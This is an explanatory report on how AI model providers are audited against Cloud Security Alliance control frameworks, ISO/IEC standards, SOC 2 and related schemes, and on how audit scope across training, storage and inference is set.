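# Auditing AI model providers against cloud security frameworks: scope, independence and frequency

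## What is audited, and against which controls

A security audit of an AI model provider examines whether the company operates the safeguards it has committed to. Model providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop, train and distribute AI models that others build on. The auditor works from a written list of safeguards, or controls, and several of the lists in use come from cloud computing, which is the renting out of computers over the internet. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry organisation that sets standards for cloud computing, publishes two of these lists. Its Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM) covers cloud services in general. Its AI Controls Matrix (AICM) includes the same controls and adds others for AI.

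### How a model provider works

To build a model, staff first collect text, images and code from the web, license more from publishers or buy it from contractors, and then clean and filter it. In training, software runs through this data on thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks, and adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model predicts well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it, which makes them the most valuable files the company has. The software also saves intermediate copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The company stores the finished weights and loads them onto other servers to answer customers' requests, which is called inference. Some providers also publish their weights for anyone to download, or give them to a cloud company that sells access.

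The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) list five environments that a provider should monitor for security events: development, training, storage, distribution and inference. The risks differ by environment. For example, an outsider can plant harmful examples in the training data, an intruder or an employee can copy the weights from storage, and a fault in the serving software can show one customer another's conversation.

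Most of this runs on cloud infrastructure because the chips, buildings and power cost more than most model providers can fund themselves. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported that Anthropic must pay three cloud businesses at least $276.2 billion, even if it leaves the capacity unused. Anthropic owes Google the most, at $121.3 billion, while Amazon is due $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. By comparison, the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. The balance between rented and owned infrastructure may change, since the filing also contains plans for Anthropic's own data centres, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Google already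 runs its models in data centres that it owns.

Ownership of the machines determines who can give the auditor evidence. A provider that rents its machines can show which of its staff have permission to read the weights, but it usually has to rely on the host to show who has a key to the room where the disks are.

### The Cloud Controls Matrix

A control is a safeguard that an organisation commits to operate, such as restricting who can read a file store. It has to be specific enough for an outsider to check, unlike a general claim such as "we protect our models". For example, if the control is that only named staff can read the folder that holds the weights, and that a manager reviews the names every quarter, an auditor can ask for the names, compare them with the permissions on the system and look for four reviews in the past year.

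The Cloud Security Alliance first issued the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM) in 2010. The current version, 4.1, has 207 controls in 17 domains, or subject areas. The Alliance's *Introductory Guidance to CCM* (2026) describes each domain in turn. Cryptography and key management has 21 controls, data security and privacy has 19, and datacentre security has 18, but interoperability and portability has only four. Every control has an identifier, a title and a control specification, which briefly states what the organisation must do.

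The controls come with implementation guidelines for the people who put them in place and auditing guidelines for the people who check them. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the auditing guidelines as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive, and expects auditors to adapt them to the service they are auditing. The Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) turns the 207 controls into 283 questions with the answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable". Mappings to other standards mark each control as having no gap, a partial gap or a full gap, so a company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, can see what it still has to do.

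The number of controls depends on the version, and older audit reports and web pages still give the older figure. The Cloud Security Alliance announced version 4 in January 2021 with 197 controls, up from 133. Version 4.1 followed on 28 January 2026. *CCM v4.1 Transition Timeline* (Skoutaris, 2026) explains that it added 11 controls and removed one identity and access management control. *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1* (Skoutaris, 2025) says the additions include scrubbing sensitive data from logs, better records of security incidents, threat modelling, and a "bill of materials" listing a service's components. The Alliance accepts entries to its public registry on either version until December 2027, so anyone who receives a CCM audit report should first check which version the auditor used.

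The part of the CCM that matters most for model providers is the division of responsibility. For each control the Alliance indicates whether it typically belongs to the cloud provider, to the customer or to both, and it does so separately for three kinds of service. Take the control of changes to a system's configuration:

- With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents little more than machines and a network, and has to manage every change to the operating system and to the applications above it.
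- With platform as a service, the cloud provider looks after the operating system as well, and the customer manages changes to its own application.
- With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program, and managing changes is mostly the cloud provider's job.

The cloud provider alone is responsible for datacentre security, although the customer should still check that the provider fulfils this responsibility. Responsibilities are typically divided this way, but the actual division varies by service, and the cloud provider should specify it.

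A model provider is on both sides of this division, as a customer of its host and as a provider to everyone who builds on its model. To control access to a model, for example, the host supplies the permission system, the model provider decides which of its engineers may read the weights, and the customer has to keep its own access keys safe. If the model provider opens a data centre, it becomes responsible for operating the 18 datacentre controls. An auditor can ask to see these responsibilities in writing. Under STA-05, one of the supply-chain controls, the Cloud Security Alliance expects a model provider to have marked every AICM control as its own, inherited from a supplier or owned by the customer.

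### What the AI Controls Matrix adds

The AICM appeared in July 2025 with 243 controls. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 controls in 18 domains. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes it as a superset of CCM v4.1, so it has 40 controls that the CCM lacks. Thirteen of these make up Model Security, which has been in the AICM since its first version and is the only domain that the CCM lacks. The other 27 are spread across the domains that the two matrices share. For instance, logging and monitoring gains two controls on recording a model's inputs and outputs. Identity and access management gains three, including a limit on the tools that an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself) can reach.

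The 13 Model Security controls cover a model from training to use. The first two cover the security of the training pipeline and the scanning of model files for vulnerabilities. Three cover whether documentation exists, meets a baseline and still matches the current model. Two deal with adversarial attacks, which are inputs or data designed to make a model misbehave. The provider must analyse which attacks threaten each model and harden it against them. The other six cover integrity checks, cryptographic signing, performance monitoring, planning for failure, the risks of openly released models, and safe file formats.

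To help users find what applies to them, the Alliance also sorts every control by type (AI-specific, cloud-specific or both), owner, layer of the technology, stage in the model's life, and threat, as Catteddu (2025) set out in *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*. The nine threat categories include data poisoning and model theft.

Ownership is more complicated than in the CCM, because an AI service often passes through more hands than a cloud service does. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) distinguishes five roles:

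- The model provider develops, trains and distributes models.
- The orchestrated service provider runs a platform that connects models to a company's systems and governs their use.
- The application provider builds the product that the end user sees.
- The AI customer uses AI services, platforms or applications in its own organisation.
- The cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure underneath.

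Each role has its own edition of the implementation and auditing guidelines. The roles describe activities, so one company may have several. A company that trains a model and also sells a chatbot built on it is both a model provider and an application provider. An auditor who uses only the model provider edition will miss the company's work as an application provider.

### The same control for a model provider and for a cloud host

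Each control has the same specification in every edition, but the checks under it differ. MDS-08, on model integrity, is an example. Under this control, an organisation calculates checksums for its model checkpoints and compares them to detect unauthorised changes. A checksum, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single number in the file gives a different string. The organisation makes the comparison at least annually, depending on risk, and whenever the checkpoints change hands. The table compares the checks for model providers with those in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026).

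| | Model provider | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor looks at | Checkpoints and every version in the release history | Model files in the host's storage |
| Evidence of a reference point | Documented baseline checksums, in a repository with access controls and backups | Integrity monitoring, by checksums or another method |
| When checks take place | At least once a year and after every transfer | At intervals that fit the level of risk |
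| What happens next | The provider sends checksums securely to those who receive the model | The host raises an alert and responds when a check fails |

The two halves depend on each other. Suppose someone alters a model on its way from the provider to the host. If the host calculates its first checksum on arrival and never compares it with the provider's, its monitoring will protect the altered file, and its auditor may find nothing wrong. The auditor of either company should therefore ask how the provider's baseline reaches the host. Even then, a matching checksum shows only that the file hasn't changed since the provider took the baseline. If someone had already poisoned the training data by then, the checksum will still match.

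The difference can be larger for controls from the CCM. I&S-06 is about keeping customers of a shared service apart. At the cloud host, the auditor tests whether one customer can get into another's systems and data across the shared network. At the model provider, the auditor looks for leaks between customers through a model version tuned for one of them or through the data and context of their requests.

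Some of the checks in the editions are in the wrong place. The specification of IAM-18 is about restricting the tools and plugins that AI agents can use, but the checks under it, in the editions for both model providers and cloud hosts, are mostly about users' identities and consent. An auditor who followed only those checks could pass a company on agent access without examining any agents. Under MDS-13, on safe file formats, the edition for model providers has checks meant for orchestrated service providers. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to use professional judgement, and the specification is the better guide where the checks don't match it.

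### The six controls on auditing itself

One domain, Audit and Assurance (A&A), covers how the organisation arranges its own audits. Its six controls give the outline of the whole process:

1. A&A-01, policy and procedures: the organisation adopts rules for auditing, applies them, and reviews them at least once a year or when something significant changes.
2. A&A-02, independent assessments: it has independent audits carried out to relevant standards at least annually.
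3. A&A-03, risk-based planning: it directs audits to where the risks are greatest, and responds to significant changes and new risks with further audits.
4. A&A-04, requirements compliance: it verifies that it complies with the standards, laws and contracts that apply.
5. A&A-05, audit management: it follows a defined process from planning through testing and conclusions to the report, including a review of earlier reports.
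6. A&A-06, remediation: it keeps a plan for correcting what auditors find, in order of risk, and reports progress to those concerned.

Cloud providers and their customers are both responsible for all six. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementing CCM* (2025) warns that customers often overlook their share, and that small start-ups in particular tend to assume Amazon or Microsoft will take care of everything. A young model provider on rented machines can easily make the same mistake. Its host's audit report, however good, will not cover the provider's own training code or its list of people with access to the weights.

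### Internal audit, external audit, self-assessment and technical testing

People use the word "audit" for several activities that deserve different amounts of trust. An organisation's own staff examine its controls in an internal audit, and an outside firm does so in an external one. Either can satisfy A&A-02, but the Cloud Security Alliance requires that the auditor, internal or external, had no part in implementing what is being examined. Internal auditors know the systems and can come back every month. External auditors have less to lose from an unwelcome conclusion, at least in principle, and customers give their reports more weight.

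A self-assessment is an organisation's own account of its controls. For AI services, it is usually a 320-question version of the CAIQ, which a company can answer about itself or send to a supplier. It is cheap and useful for finding gaps before an auditor does. But if the security team assesses its own work, there has been no independent review, and A&A-02 remains unmet. The Alliance's assurance programme, STAR for AI, places self-assessments at Level 1 and third-party audits at Level 2.

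Technical testing means trying the system out. In red teaming, the best-known form, testers act as attackers and try to make the model produce forbidden output, leak data or misuse its tools. The guidelines for model providers call such exercises "technical audits", which can be confusing because the auditor does not normally carry them out. The auditor determines under A&A-05 whether the company has formalised and documented them, and under other controls whether it tests regularly and whether the findings lead to improvements.

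Auditors use red teaming as evidence. It can quickly reveal a weakness that wouldn't appear in any policy document, but it doesn't show whether former employees still have access to the weights. A company could do well on these controls even if testers repeatedly broke the model, provided it documented the exercise thoroughly and acted on the results. Anyone relying on the audit to judge the strength of the model itself should also ask for the test report and check who did the testing, for how long and with what access.

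## Choosing between self-assessment, certification and attestation

A model provider can show customers how it protects its models in three main ways. It can answer a questionnaire about itself, ask a certification body to audit its management system, or hire an accountant to examine its controls. The Cloud Security Alliance accepts all three for STAR for AI, the first at Level 1 and the other two at Level 2, and publishes the results in a public registry. Buyers using the registry need to know who examined what, because some entries involve much less checking than others.

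### The AI-CAIQ questionnaire

The cheapest option is the AI-CAIQ, the Alliance's questionnaire for AI services, which has 320 questions in version 1.1. The company's own staff do all the work:

1. They answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable".
2. They describe how the company operates the control, and where its responsibility ends and the customer's begins.
3. They submit the questionnaire to the registry, where anyone can read it.

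A provider can answer "yes" for a control that isn't fully in place. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allows this if the gaps are minor and the provider documents them, its plan for closing them and a target date. For example, a provider might calculate checksums for its released models but not yet for every checkpoint. Buyers should read the explanation beside each answer and ask about any target date that has passed.

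The version of a self-assessment questionnaire also matters. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.0.2* came out in October 2025, before the AI Controls Matrix (AICM) gained its newest controls, so a company that used this version has not answered questions about those controls.

A published questionnaire shows that the company has worked through the AICM and is willing to stand by its answers in public. Nobody outside the company has checked the answers, so the questionnaire is not evidence that they are true. Buyers can still use it to compare suppliers, since they all answer the same questions, and to decide what to ask next. If a company that trains its own models has marked the questions on training data "not applicable", a buyer should ask why.

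### Automated scoring with Valid-AI-ted

The Cloud Security Alliance's Valid-AI-ted tool uses a large language model to grade completed questionnaires (*Valid-AI-ted Overview*, 2025). The company uploads its questionnaire and receives a report with a grade for each question and domain. If the overall score is high enough, a badge appears beside the company's name in the registry. If not, the company can improve its answers and try again. Only the company receives the grades, according to the Alliance's June 2025 announcement of the original cloud version.

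The Cloud Security Alliance's *Submit to the STAR Registry* lists the service at $595, or free for the Alliance's corporate members. The price includes up to ten scoring attempts within a year.

The badge has a narrow meaning. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) explained when it launched the AI version that a passing self-assessment had met its benchmarks for completeness, clarity and governance maturity. The tool works from what the company has written. In *Valid-AI-ted*, Reavis (2025), the Alliance's chief executive, described the tool as a quality check on self-assessments and presented a registry that draws continuously on system settings and audit logs as a long-term aim.

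A company with ten attempts and detailed feedback could raise its score by rewriting its answers, without changing any controls. The scoring still helps buyers, because a complete answer names a procedure they can ask to see, whereas they can't verify an answer such as "we follow best practice". A buyer who wants more than the badge can ask the company for the graded report.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certification

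Certification brings in an outside auditor. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are both standards for management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines with which an organisation manages some part of its work. ISO/IEC 27001 is about information security and ISO/IEC 42001 is about AI. The process is much the same for both:

1. The company decides which parts of its business the system covers, assesses the risks and chooses controls. It records its choices in a Statement of Applicability, with reasons for any of the standard's listed controls that it leaves out.
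2. An accredited certification body, which is an audit firm that a national authority has approved for this work, reviews the documents.
3. Its auditors then interview staff and look at samples of records to see whether the system works in practice.
4. If the results are satisfactory, the certification body issues a certificate. The detailed audit report normally stays with the company.

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover considerably different subjects. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company protects information from theft, alteration and loss, including model weights if they are in scope. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their effects on people and manages them from design to retirement. *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* (Colby, 2026) counts 38 controls under nine themes in the annex to ISO/IEC 42001, and finds that the standard puts more weight on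 governance and leadership than the AICM, which puts more on technical security. A buyer mainly worried about stolen weights will usually learn more from an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, provided that its scope includes the systems that store the weights.

The most important part of a certificate is the description of its scope. Auditdata (2026), a company in Copenhagen, has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for using AI in software development, consulting and internal processes. The certificate refers to a dated Statement of Applicability and does not permit the company to label its products as certified. This is adequate for a company that uses AI, but if a model provider had a certificate with the same wording, a customer could conclude nothing from it about how the provider trains or stores its models.

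Even with a suitable scope, ISO/IEC 42001 leaves auditors a lot of room for interpretation. IAF (2025), the international association of accreditation bodies, reported after an accreditation pilot that the standard is intentionally general and that higher-risk settings need an additional scheme with testable criteria and sampling rules. Certification in forestry and food safety already works this way. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the certification bodies themselves, which will help, but auditors still need specific criteria to test.

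### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves open

In the Alliance's current control-by-control mapping, which Bregkou summarises, ISO/IEC 42001 fully matches 145 of the 247 AICM controls (59%), partly matches 97 (39%) and has no equivalent for five (2%). A company certified only to ISO/IEC 42001 should therefore expect further work on 102 controls before it can claim to meet the AICM.

The other 145 still need checking, because the mapping compares the wording of two documents, and a broad requirement in one can match a precise control in the other. The certification auditor must confirm that the company meets the broad requirement but need not have checked the precise control. The company may also have left some ISO controls out of its Statement of Applicability, or the training systems out of the scope.

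A company certified to both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 is likely to have fewer gaps to close. Reavis (2025) noted in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping* that the first version of the mapping also pointed to controls in ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion, ISO/IEC 27002, that could make up for partial matches.

The mapping is most useful as a work list. Schellman's *From Cloud Security to AI Assurance* (2025) suggests turning it into a checklist for internal audits, running mock audits, and collecting policies, logs and reports for each mapped control. Schellman is an audit firm that sells such certifications, but the advice is sensible for anyone. If a company can't find evidence for one of the 145 controls, it has found a gap that the mapping doesn't show.

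### Certification extended by the AICM

A certification body can also examine the AICM controls during its ISO audit. These controls supply the specific criteria that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) sets rules for this examination, which add to the general rules that certification bodies already follow. The company extends the scope of its existing management system to include the AICM, and the auditors assess the management system and the controls together.

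The auditors also judge how well the company manages its controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) introduces a maturity model for this purpose, with guidance on scoring each area. The Alliance has long used maturity scores in its certification for cloud services, and Linford & Co, an American audit firm, has described how they work there. The auditor first establishes that the controls are in place and operating effectively, and then gives each of the 17 CCM domains a score from 1 to 15:

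| Score | The company's approach |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | No formal approach |
| 4–6 | Reactive |
| 7–9 | Proactive |
| 10–12 | Based on improvement |
| 13–15 | Optimising |

A major nonconformity, a serious failure to meet a requirement, caps the domain's score at six. The average score across all domains determines the award: bronze from three, silver from six and gold above nine.

An average can hide a weak domain. A company that scores ten in 16 domains and six in the seventeenth averages about 9.8 and still gets gold. If the six is for identity and access management, the weakness may be in the area that would most worry a buyer of AI services.

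Outsiders rarely see the scores, which do not appear on the certificate. Microsoft's *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) STAR Certification* describes the results as part of an internal report that companies use to decide what to improve. A buyer should ask for the scores by domain, starting with Model Security if the audit covered the AICM.

A certificate extended in this way shows that an independent auditor has assessed the company against AICM controls within the stated scope. This is considerably more than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows by itself, but the reader still can't see which tests the auditor carried out.

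### SOC 2 attestation, with and without the AICM

A SOC 2 examination produces a long report with an accountant's opinion. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules, and the work has three steps:

1. The company describes its service and lists the controls it uses to meet the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. Every SOC 2 report covers security. The company decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.
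2. A certified public accountant examines the description and the controls. For a Type 1 report, the question is whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period of several months.
3. The accountant writes the report. A Type 2 report lists the tests and their results, including exceptions, which are cases where a control failed.

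Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read an attestation report, but it gives them much more detail than a certificate. They might learn, for instance, that the accountant picked 25 new employees, checked who had approved their access, and found that one had no approval.

A SOC 2 report by itself is weak evidence about AI models. The criteria date from 2017, before generative AI products existed, and the AICPA last revised the explanatory notes in 2022. The criteria include general requirements on access, changes and monitoring, which an accountant can apply to AI systems, but no specific requirements for model weights, poisoned training data or prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads).

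The company also writes its own list of controls, and the accountant tests the controls on that list. For example, two model providers might both have to show that they restrict access to sensitive information. One lists a rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights, and the accountant tests a sample of approvals. The other lists only controls over its customer database, so the accountant tests those. Both can receive a clean report, in which the accountant has no reservations, although nobody has examined access to the second provider's weights.

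Adding the AICM deals with part of this problem. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (2026) covers what it calls a SOC 2+ engagement, in which the accountant examines the company against both the AICM and the AICPA's criteria. Coalfire's *Preparing for STAR Attestation in AI* explains that the AI criteria supplement the SOC 2 report rather than replace it. For the older cloud services programme, Microsoft's *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) STAR Attestation* describes a Type 2 examination by a certified public accountant who also holds a cloud security qualification from the Alliance.

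Common criteria make it harder for a provider to leave out an awkward subject unnoticed. Two reports may still differ, since each accountant designs the tests and each company defines the service. A buyer comparing suppliers should read the tests for the same few controls in both reports. Anyone commissioning such an examination should ask for a Type 2 report, because good design on one date is a poor guide to what staff do for the rest of the year.

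### How STAR for AI Level 2 changed

Companies have been able to earn a Level 2 entry under two different sets of rules. In August 2025, Reavis announced plans for a "provisional Level 2" that would combine an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a scored self-assessment. The Alliance launched it on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft and Zendesk were the first companies to qualify.

At that point, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and a passing score from Valid-AI-ted to qualify. An outside auditor had examined the management system, but the AICM controls were assessed only through the company's own answers and automated grading. A provider could write that it regularly compared the checksums of its models and qualify without an auditor checking any comparison. The Alliance was fairly open about this, calling the designation an "initial version" and promising to develop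 it further.

On 5 March 2026, the Alliance published requirements for certification bodies, guidance for their auditors and guidelines for accountants. These documents made the AICM part of the outside audit. They also allowed companies to build on ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 as well as ISO/IEC 42001, previously the only option.

Public descriptions of Level 2 were slow to reflect changes. Colby, of Linford & Co, still wrote in August 2026 that it required ISO/IEC 42001. An earlier version of the Cloud Security Alliance's web page, *CSA STAR for AI*, has the same requirement. In November, *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level* (Catugal, 2026) reported the launch of Level 2 as news, almost a year after the first companies had earned it.

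The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* contains the current rules and lists four routes. The Alliance's *Get Listed or Manage Your Listing* identifies who carries out each one. On every route, the company also needs an AI-CAIQ that has passed Valid-AI-ted.

| Route | Who examines the company | What they examine | Which company it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
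| ISO/IEC 27001 | Accredited certification body | Information security management and the AICM controls | One that already has ISO/IEC 27001 and doesn't need ISO/IEC 42001 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Accredited certification body | Both management systems and the AICM controls | One with customers in heavily regulated industries |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Accredited certification body | AI management and the AICM controls | One that already has ISO/IEC 42001 and wants to show specific safeguards |
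| SOC 2 | Accredited assessment firm | The company's SOC 2 controls and the AICM controls | One whose customers already ask for SOC 2 reports |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the combined ISO route as the broadest. If a model provider is starting from nothing and its main concern is theft or tampering, ISO/IEC 27001 with the AICM is probably the better first step, since together they cover ordinary security and model-specific safeguards. ISO/IEC 42001 can follow when customers ask how the company decides which models to build and release. Large American customers may want a SOC 2 report whatever else the provider has.

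The Cloud Security Alliance's *Zero-to-Hero* (2026) sets out the steps, in order, for companies that choose an ISO route. They set up an AI management system, align it with the AICM, complete the questionnaire, publish it at Level 1 if they wish, and then prepare for and undergo the audit. Completing the questionnaire before the audit is worthwhile on any route, because the company finds missing evidence while it still has time to act.

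At the end, the certification auditor, not the company, must submit the certificate to the registry, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026). The registry charges a fee on top of the auditor's bill, based on the number of employees in scope. The Alliance's price list ranges from €600 to €12,000 for a certificate and from $650 to $13,300 for an attestation.

The date of a Level 2 entry matters to buyers as much as the level. Entries from before March 2026 follow the original rules. For later entries, buyers should still ask for the certificate or report and check that it mentions the AICM, because the badge alone doesn't show what the auditor did.

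### Alternatives: BSI C5, AIC4 and AIUC-1

Customers in Germany may instead ask for an audit against criteria published by the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Its C5 catalogue contains security criteria for cloud services, and AIC4 adds criteria for AI services that run in the cloud. As with SOC 2, an independent auditor examines the service and writes a report, but the BSI's criteria are detailed, so the company has less freedom to decide what the auditor will test.

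AIC4 is the closest of these alternatives to the AICM. In Bregkou's comparison, it fully matches 210 of the 247 controls, partly matches 34 and has no equivalent for three. A provider that already has a C5 and AIC4 report should be able to reuse much of the evidence. But the BSI published AIC4 in 2021, before chatbots based on large language models were widely used, so a buyer should ask how the auditor applied the criteria to such a model.

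AIUC-1 is a certification for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. It fully matches only 70 AICM controls, partly matches 73 and has no equivalent for 104. Bregkou explains that 97 of those 104 controls were omitted deliberately, because AIUC-1 leaves subjects such as physical security, staff, laptops and business continuity to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. The other seven include testing AI incident plans and using safe file formats for models.

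The Alliance rates both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 "high" for alignment with the AICM, even though ISO/IEC 42001 fully matches twice as many controls. The number of matched controls is a better guide than the rating. AIUC-1 suits a company that sells agents and already has a general security audit. It would be a poor choice as the only audit of a company that trains models, because it leaves out much of the security around the models. The STAR registry can display an AIUC-1 certificate beside a company's other entries, but AIUC-1 is not a route to Level 2.

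### Which assessment answers which question

| What the buyer wants to know | Assessment | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| What does the provider claim to do about each AICM control? | AI-CAIQ | The published answers, with their version and any target dates |
| Are those answers complete and clear? | Valid-AI-ted | The graded report, which only the company receives |
| Does the provider manage information security systematically? | ISO/IEC 27001 | The certificate, its scope and the Statement of Applicability |
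| Does it have a working system for governing its AI? | ISO/IEC 42001 | The same documents, with a check that the scope includes developing models |
| Has an outside auditor assessed its safeguards for AI models? | ISO certification extended by the AICM | A certificate that mentions the AICM, and the maturity scores by domain |
| Which tests did the auditor run on those safeguards, and what failed? | SOC 2 Type 2 with AICM criteria | The full report, including tests and exceptions |
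| Does an AI cloud service meet the German government's criteria? | BSI C5 with AIC4 | The auditor's reports on both catalogues |
| Has an outsider assessed the safety and reliability of an AI agent? | AIUC-1 | The certificate, and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report for general security |

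## Setting the audit boundary across training, storage and inference

An audit report on a model provider applies only to the systems, sites, teams and period within its scope, which the provider largely decides. Two providers can therefore have the same certificate even though auditors examined the training systems of one and only the customer-facing service of the other. Whoever commissions an audit has to settle the scope before testing starts, and readers of the report should check it before the results.

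### What the AICM requires

The specification of control A&A-02 requires a yearly independent audit but doesn't list the environments it must cover. In the guidelines for the control, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to obtain the company's existing reports and confirm that they cover training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. A provider whose yearly audit covers only its API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests to the model, would meet the wording of the control but fail this check.

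Two other controls include more places. The guidelines for LOG-03, on security monitoring, add development, storage and distribution. The last two matter because finished weights spend most of their time in storage and leave the company through distribution. I&S-05, on keeping environments apart, adds testing. An auditor who wants a single checklist can combine the three controls and ask about data pipelines, development, training, testing, storage, distribution and inference.

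The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives looser advice to the providers themselves. A&A-02 calls for assessments of the components, processes and data a provider is responsible for, as defined by its own scope of services and products. On its own, this could allow a company that describes itself as an API seller to leave out training, but A&A-05 calls for audit plans to include model development, training data quality and inference systems. Together, the clauses favour including training, and a provider that omits it should have to explain why.

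### How to draw the boundary

The work has five steps:

1. List every environment. Cloud bills are a good place to start, because a forgotten account still costs money. For models, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors take an inventory from the company's model registry and compare it with the logs of training jobs. The same comparison can turn up a cluster that nobody listed.
2. Trace where data and weights go. Take one released model and follow it back to its training data and forward to every server that runs it. Note each copy, each checkpoint and each account that can read or change them, including anything the company shares with outside researchers.
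3. Assign each control to the provider or a supplier, separately for each environment, because the answer for an owned cluster will often differ from the answer for a rented one.
4. Write the scope statement. It should name the service, environments, teams and sites, the date or period, and any supplier whose controls the auditor will not test.
5. Give a reason for every exclusion that an outsider could check.

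A common reason for leaving a research system out of the audit is that it "isn't production", but this describes how the company uses the system, not what it stores there. A better reason would be that the system has no full set of weights and can't connect to where the company stores them. The auditor can test both claims, and the guidelines for I&S-05 already cover part of the test. They have auditors check that permissions separate production from other environments and that models move between them only with documented approval. If researchers can freely copy production weights into their own system, the separation that would justify the exclusion doesn't exist.

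An auditor can also check proposed exclusions against the company's own risk documents. I&S-08 requires the company to identify high-risk environments by the sensitivity of their data, their exposure to threats and their importance to the business. Excluding any of these environments from the audit needs a very strong justification.

### The system description in a SOC 2 report

In a SOC 2 report, the company's management writes the system description, which sets out the audit boundary and covers infrastructure, software, people, data and procedures. Such reports are usually confidential, but METR, a nonprofit with about 30 staff that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published its own in full. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform on which it runs these tests.

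The description precisely defines the audit's scope. The scope includes the platform's interfaces, the servers that run the tests, the databases, the service that passes requests on to AI models, and the web page where staff view results. It also includes the tools for deploying code, managing secrets and raising alerts. It excludes developer sandboxes, where engineers try things out, and all non-production accounts, a choice some readers may disagree with.

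Under METR's general rule, the audit boundary includes whatever directly supports the service and excludes whatever supports it indirectly. The rule works well for a testing platform, but a model provider could use it to exclude training. The provider's API depends on training, but the training run ends before the API answers its first request, so management could call training indirect support.

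The auditor is unlikely to stop this. In the METR report, the auditor, Insight Assurance, examines the description against the AICPA's criteria but warns that the description serves the common needs of many readers and may omit things that matter to a particular one. A buyer worried about stolen weights is one such reader.

### The scope statement and Statement of Applicability in ISO audits

In ISO certification, the scope statement on the certificate describes where the management system applies, and the Statement of Applicability lists the controls that apply there.

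Readers need both documents because neither reveals the gaps in the other. For instance, a model provider could apply all 93 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 only to its customer service platform. Its Statement of Applicability would show no exclusions, even though the auditors had not examined any training clusters.

Scope statements vary a lot in detail. Schellman issued a fairly informative one to OneTrust, a maker of privacy software. It names the products, the two clouds that host the production accounts, the departments (including research and development), and the version and date of the Statement of Applicability. A list of departments would be particularly useful in a model provider's scope statement because it would show whether the research staff are in scope.

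ServiceNow, which sells business software, describes its ISO/IEC 42001 scope as "limited to" the management system that supports its own AI product, along with the agents and tools that use in-house and outside models, so a reader should assume that anything not listed is out of scope. Scope details may also be at the back of a certificate. EY CertifyPoint (2026) put them there when it reissued Google Cloud's quality management certificate, so a picture of the front page isn't enough to confirm what was covered.

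### Rented clusters and cloud hosts

A subservice organisation is a supplier whose controls a company needs, together with its own, to keep its promises to customers. The host of a rented training cluster is one example. A large model provider may have several. Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure each provide infrastructure for all of Anthropic's products, according to ConductAtlas's copy of the supplier list that Anthropic publishes.

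A SOC 2 report can deal with a subservice organisation in two ways:

- Under the carve-out method, the description identifies the supplier and lists the kinds of controls that the company expects it to operate. The accountant does not test them.
- Under the inclusive method, the description also covers the supplier's relevant controls, and the accountant tests them along with the company's own.

METR used the carve-out method for AWS. The report lists two controls that AWS is assumed to operate: guarding the data centres and destroying old equipment. Insight Assurance's opinion depends on AWS applying both controls, but the firm did not examine whether AWS did. Instead, METR's management reviews AWS's own SOC 2 report every year.

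The list includes only two controls, which is few given how much AWS does for METR. The platform uses AWS's managed database and its managed version of Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. AWS therefore also has to patch the underlying software and keep its customers' systems separate, but the list includes neither task. Anyone relying on a report like this should also check the host's report for such controls.

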